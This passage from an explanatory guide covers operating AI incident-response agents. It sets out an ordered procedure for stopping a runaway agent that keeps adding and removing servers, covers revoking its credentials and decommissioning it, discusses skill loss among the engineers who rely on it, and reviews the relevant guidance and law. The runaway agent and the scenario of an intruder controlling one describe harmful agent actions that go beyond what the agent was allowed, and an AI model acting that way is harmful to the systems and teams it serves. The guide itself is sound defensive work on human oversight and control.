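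Memory can also spoil the test, because an agent that has since saved the correct cause may read it in its notes. A fair replay needs the agent's memory as it was before the incident. It also needs the original logs, which the monitoring system may have deleted, and the settings at the time of the incident, which engineers have probably changed. A replayed diagnosis can't show whether the proposed repair would have worked.

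### Stopping an agent in order

Suppose the incident agent starts adding and removing a renewal server every few minutes. The engineer could cancel the current run, but the next alarm would start another one. She should therefore stop it in this order:

1. **Disable the triggers.** She pauses the event triggers and schedules, and checks whether other agents or scripts can start this one. With AWS's agent, a message to a completed investigation can also resume it, so she tells the team not to send any.
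2. **Halt the current runs.** Cancelling a run may leave a tool call in progress, so she watches the audit log until the agent's changes stop. Since 2 December, AWS has documented how to stop a mitigation plan partway through and roll back its changes.
3. **Revoke the credentials.** She blocks the agent's role and cancels its tokens for GitHub, the chat program and any other service. Temporary credentials can keep working until they expire, so the block has to cover those too. She then checks that each old credential fails, because it is easy to cancel the wrong one, as Cline did.
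4. **Find half-finished changes.** She searches the audit log for the agent's identity and compares the live settings with the declared ones. The agent may have raised a limit on one copy of the service but not the other, or left behind a temporary server that it meant to remove. It may also have left pull requests open or still hold a lock that blocks other changes.
5. **Hand the work to people.** She redirects alarms that went only to the agent, and gives her colleague a list of open incidents and pending approvals.

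If she suspects that an intruder controls the agent, she should revoke the credentials first. This may interrupt a change halfway, but an intruder could do more damage in the time it takes to find every trigger.

When an operator asks for human support, AWS's agent already collects much of the information needed for the handover. According to AWS, it passes on a timeline, the affected resources, recent changes, the actions it recommended and an assessment of the impact. The person taking over also needs to know which actions the agent had started but not finished.

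If the agent's diagnoses are good and only its actions are harmful, she may be able to remove its write permission instead of stopping everything. That solves the immediate problem and lets the engineers keep using its diagnoses during the incident.

Retiring an agent permanently takes more work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a standard for Australian government bodies, calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* adds that decommissioning covers the agent's data, memory stores, tools and logs. The library should export the records it needs before deleting anything. Even replacing an access token for AWS's remote server can hide records, because chats created with the old token no longer appear there.

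### Practising without the agent

Someone has to take over when the agent stops, and that person may be out of practice. If the library has 24 incidents a year, its two engineers handle 12 each. If the agent handles 20 of the 24, each engineer is left with two, probably the hardest.

Studies in medicine and aviation suggest that relying on automation can weaken people's own skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop.

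Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' manual control remained fairly good, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognizing instrument failures. If engineers lose skills in the same way, they will still know how to restart a server but will be slower to work out which one is at fault. Diagnosis is also the task that teams most readily give to agents. The study did not test engineers, so applying its results to them is only a plausible inference.

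The library could hold a practice session every three months. One engineer gets the alarm and logs from an old incident, without the agent's findings, and has to name the cause and a safe repair. The team records how long this takes and whether engineers are getting slower. The engineers can also use the session to follow the shutdown steps on a test copy of the agent. They may discover that only one person can revoke the agent's credentials, or that some alarms go only to the agent.

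### Official guidance and when the law applies

The joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May sets a stricter limit than many vendors do. Under it, organizations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never grant it broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would rule out letting an agent change an important production service. But the guidance also describes how to handle high-stakes actions, with approval from several agents and a person, so the agencies evidently expect some organizations to go further. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organizations should be able to review an agent's actions, reverse them where necessary and halt the agent.

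This guidance is advice for most companies, but some already have binding rules for changing their systems. Businesses that handle payment card data must generally follow the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. For each production change to the systems it covers, the standard requires a documented reason, approval by an authorized party, testing and a way to return to a secure state. If the library takes card payments for overdue books, these rules might cover its payment page even though they don't cover the rest of the site.

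The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. These firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their IT systems. A supplementary regulation also requires whoever approves a change to be independent of whoever requests or makes it. DORA doesn't mention AI agents, so it is uncertain whether a second agent running on the same model would count as independent. It is also unclear whether a firm may approve a type of rollback in advance and let an agent perform it at night. The rules allow emergency changes to be assessed and approved afterwards, which might cover some of these rollbacks. A software company outside finance may face similar demands in its contracts with banks.

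The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including human oversight and record-keeping. Telukunta and colleagues give August 2026 as the start of the oversight duties, but an amendment has since postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

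The list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud providers and data centers. The Act's introduction describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, such as fire alarm controls in a cloud computing center. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent therefore doesn't become high-risk just by working in a data center.

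The library's agent would therefore almost certainly fall outside this category, as would most agents that investigate slow pages or reduce cloud bills. An agent that controls a data center's cooling or fire protection could fall inside it. The hardest agents to classify are those that maintain software that people's safety depends on indirectly, such as a cloud service that carries emergency calls. Their operators should get legal advice well before December 2027.
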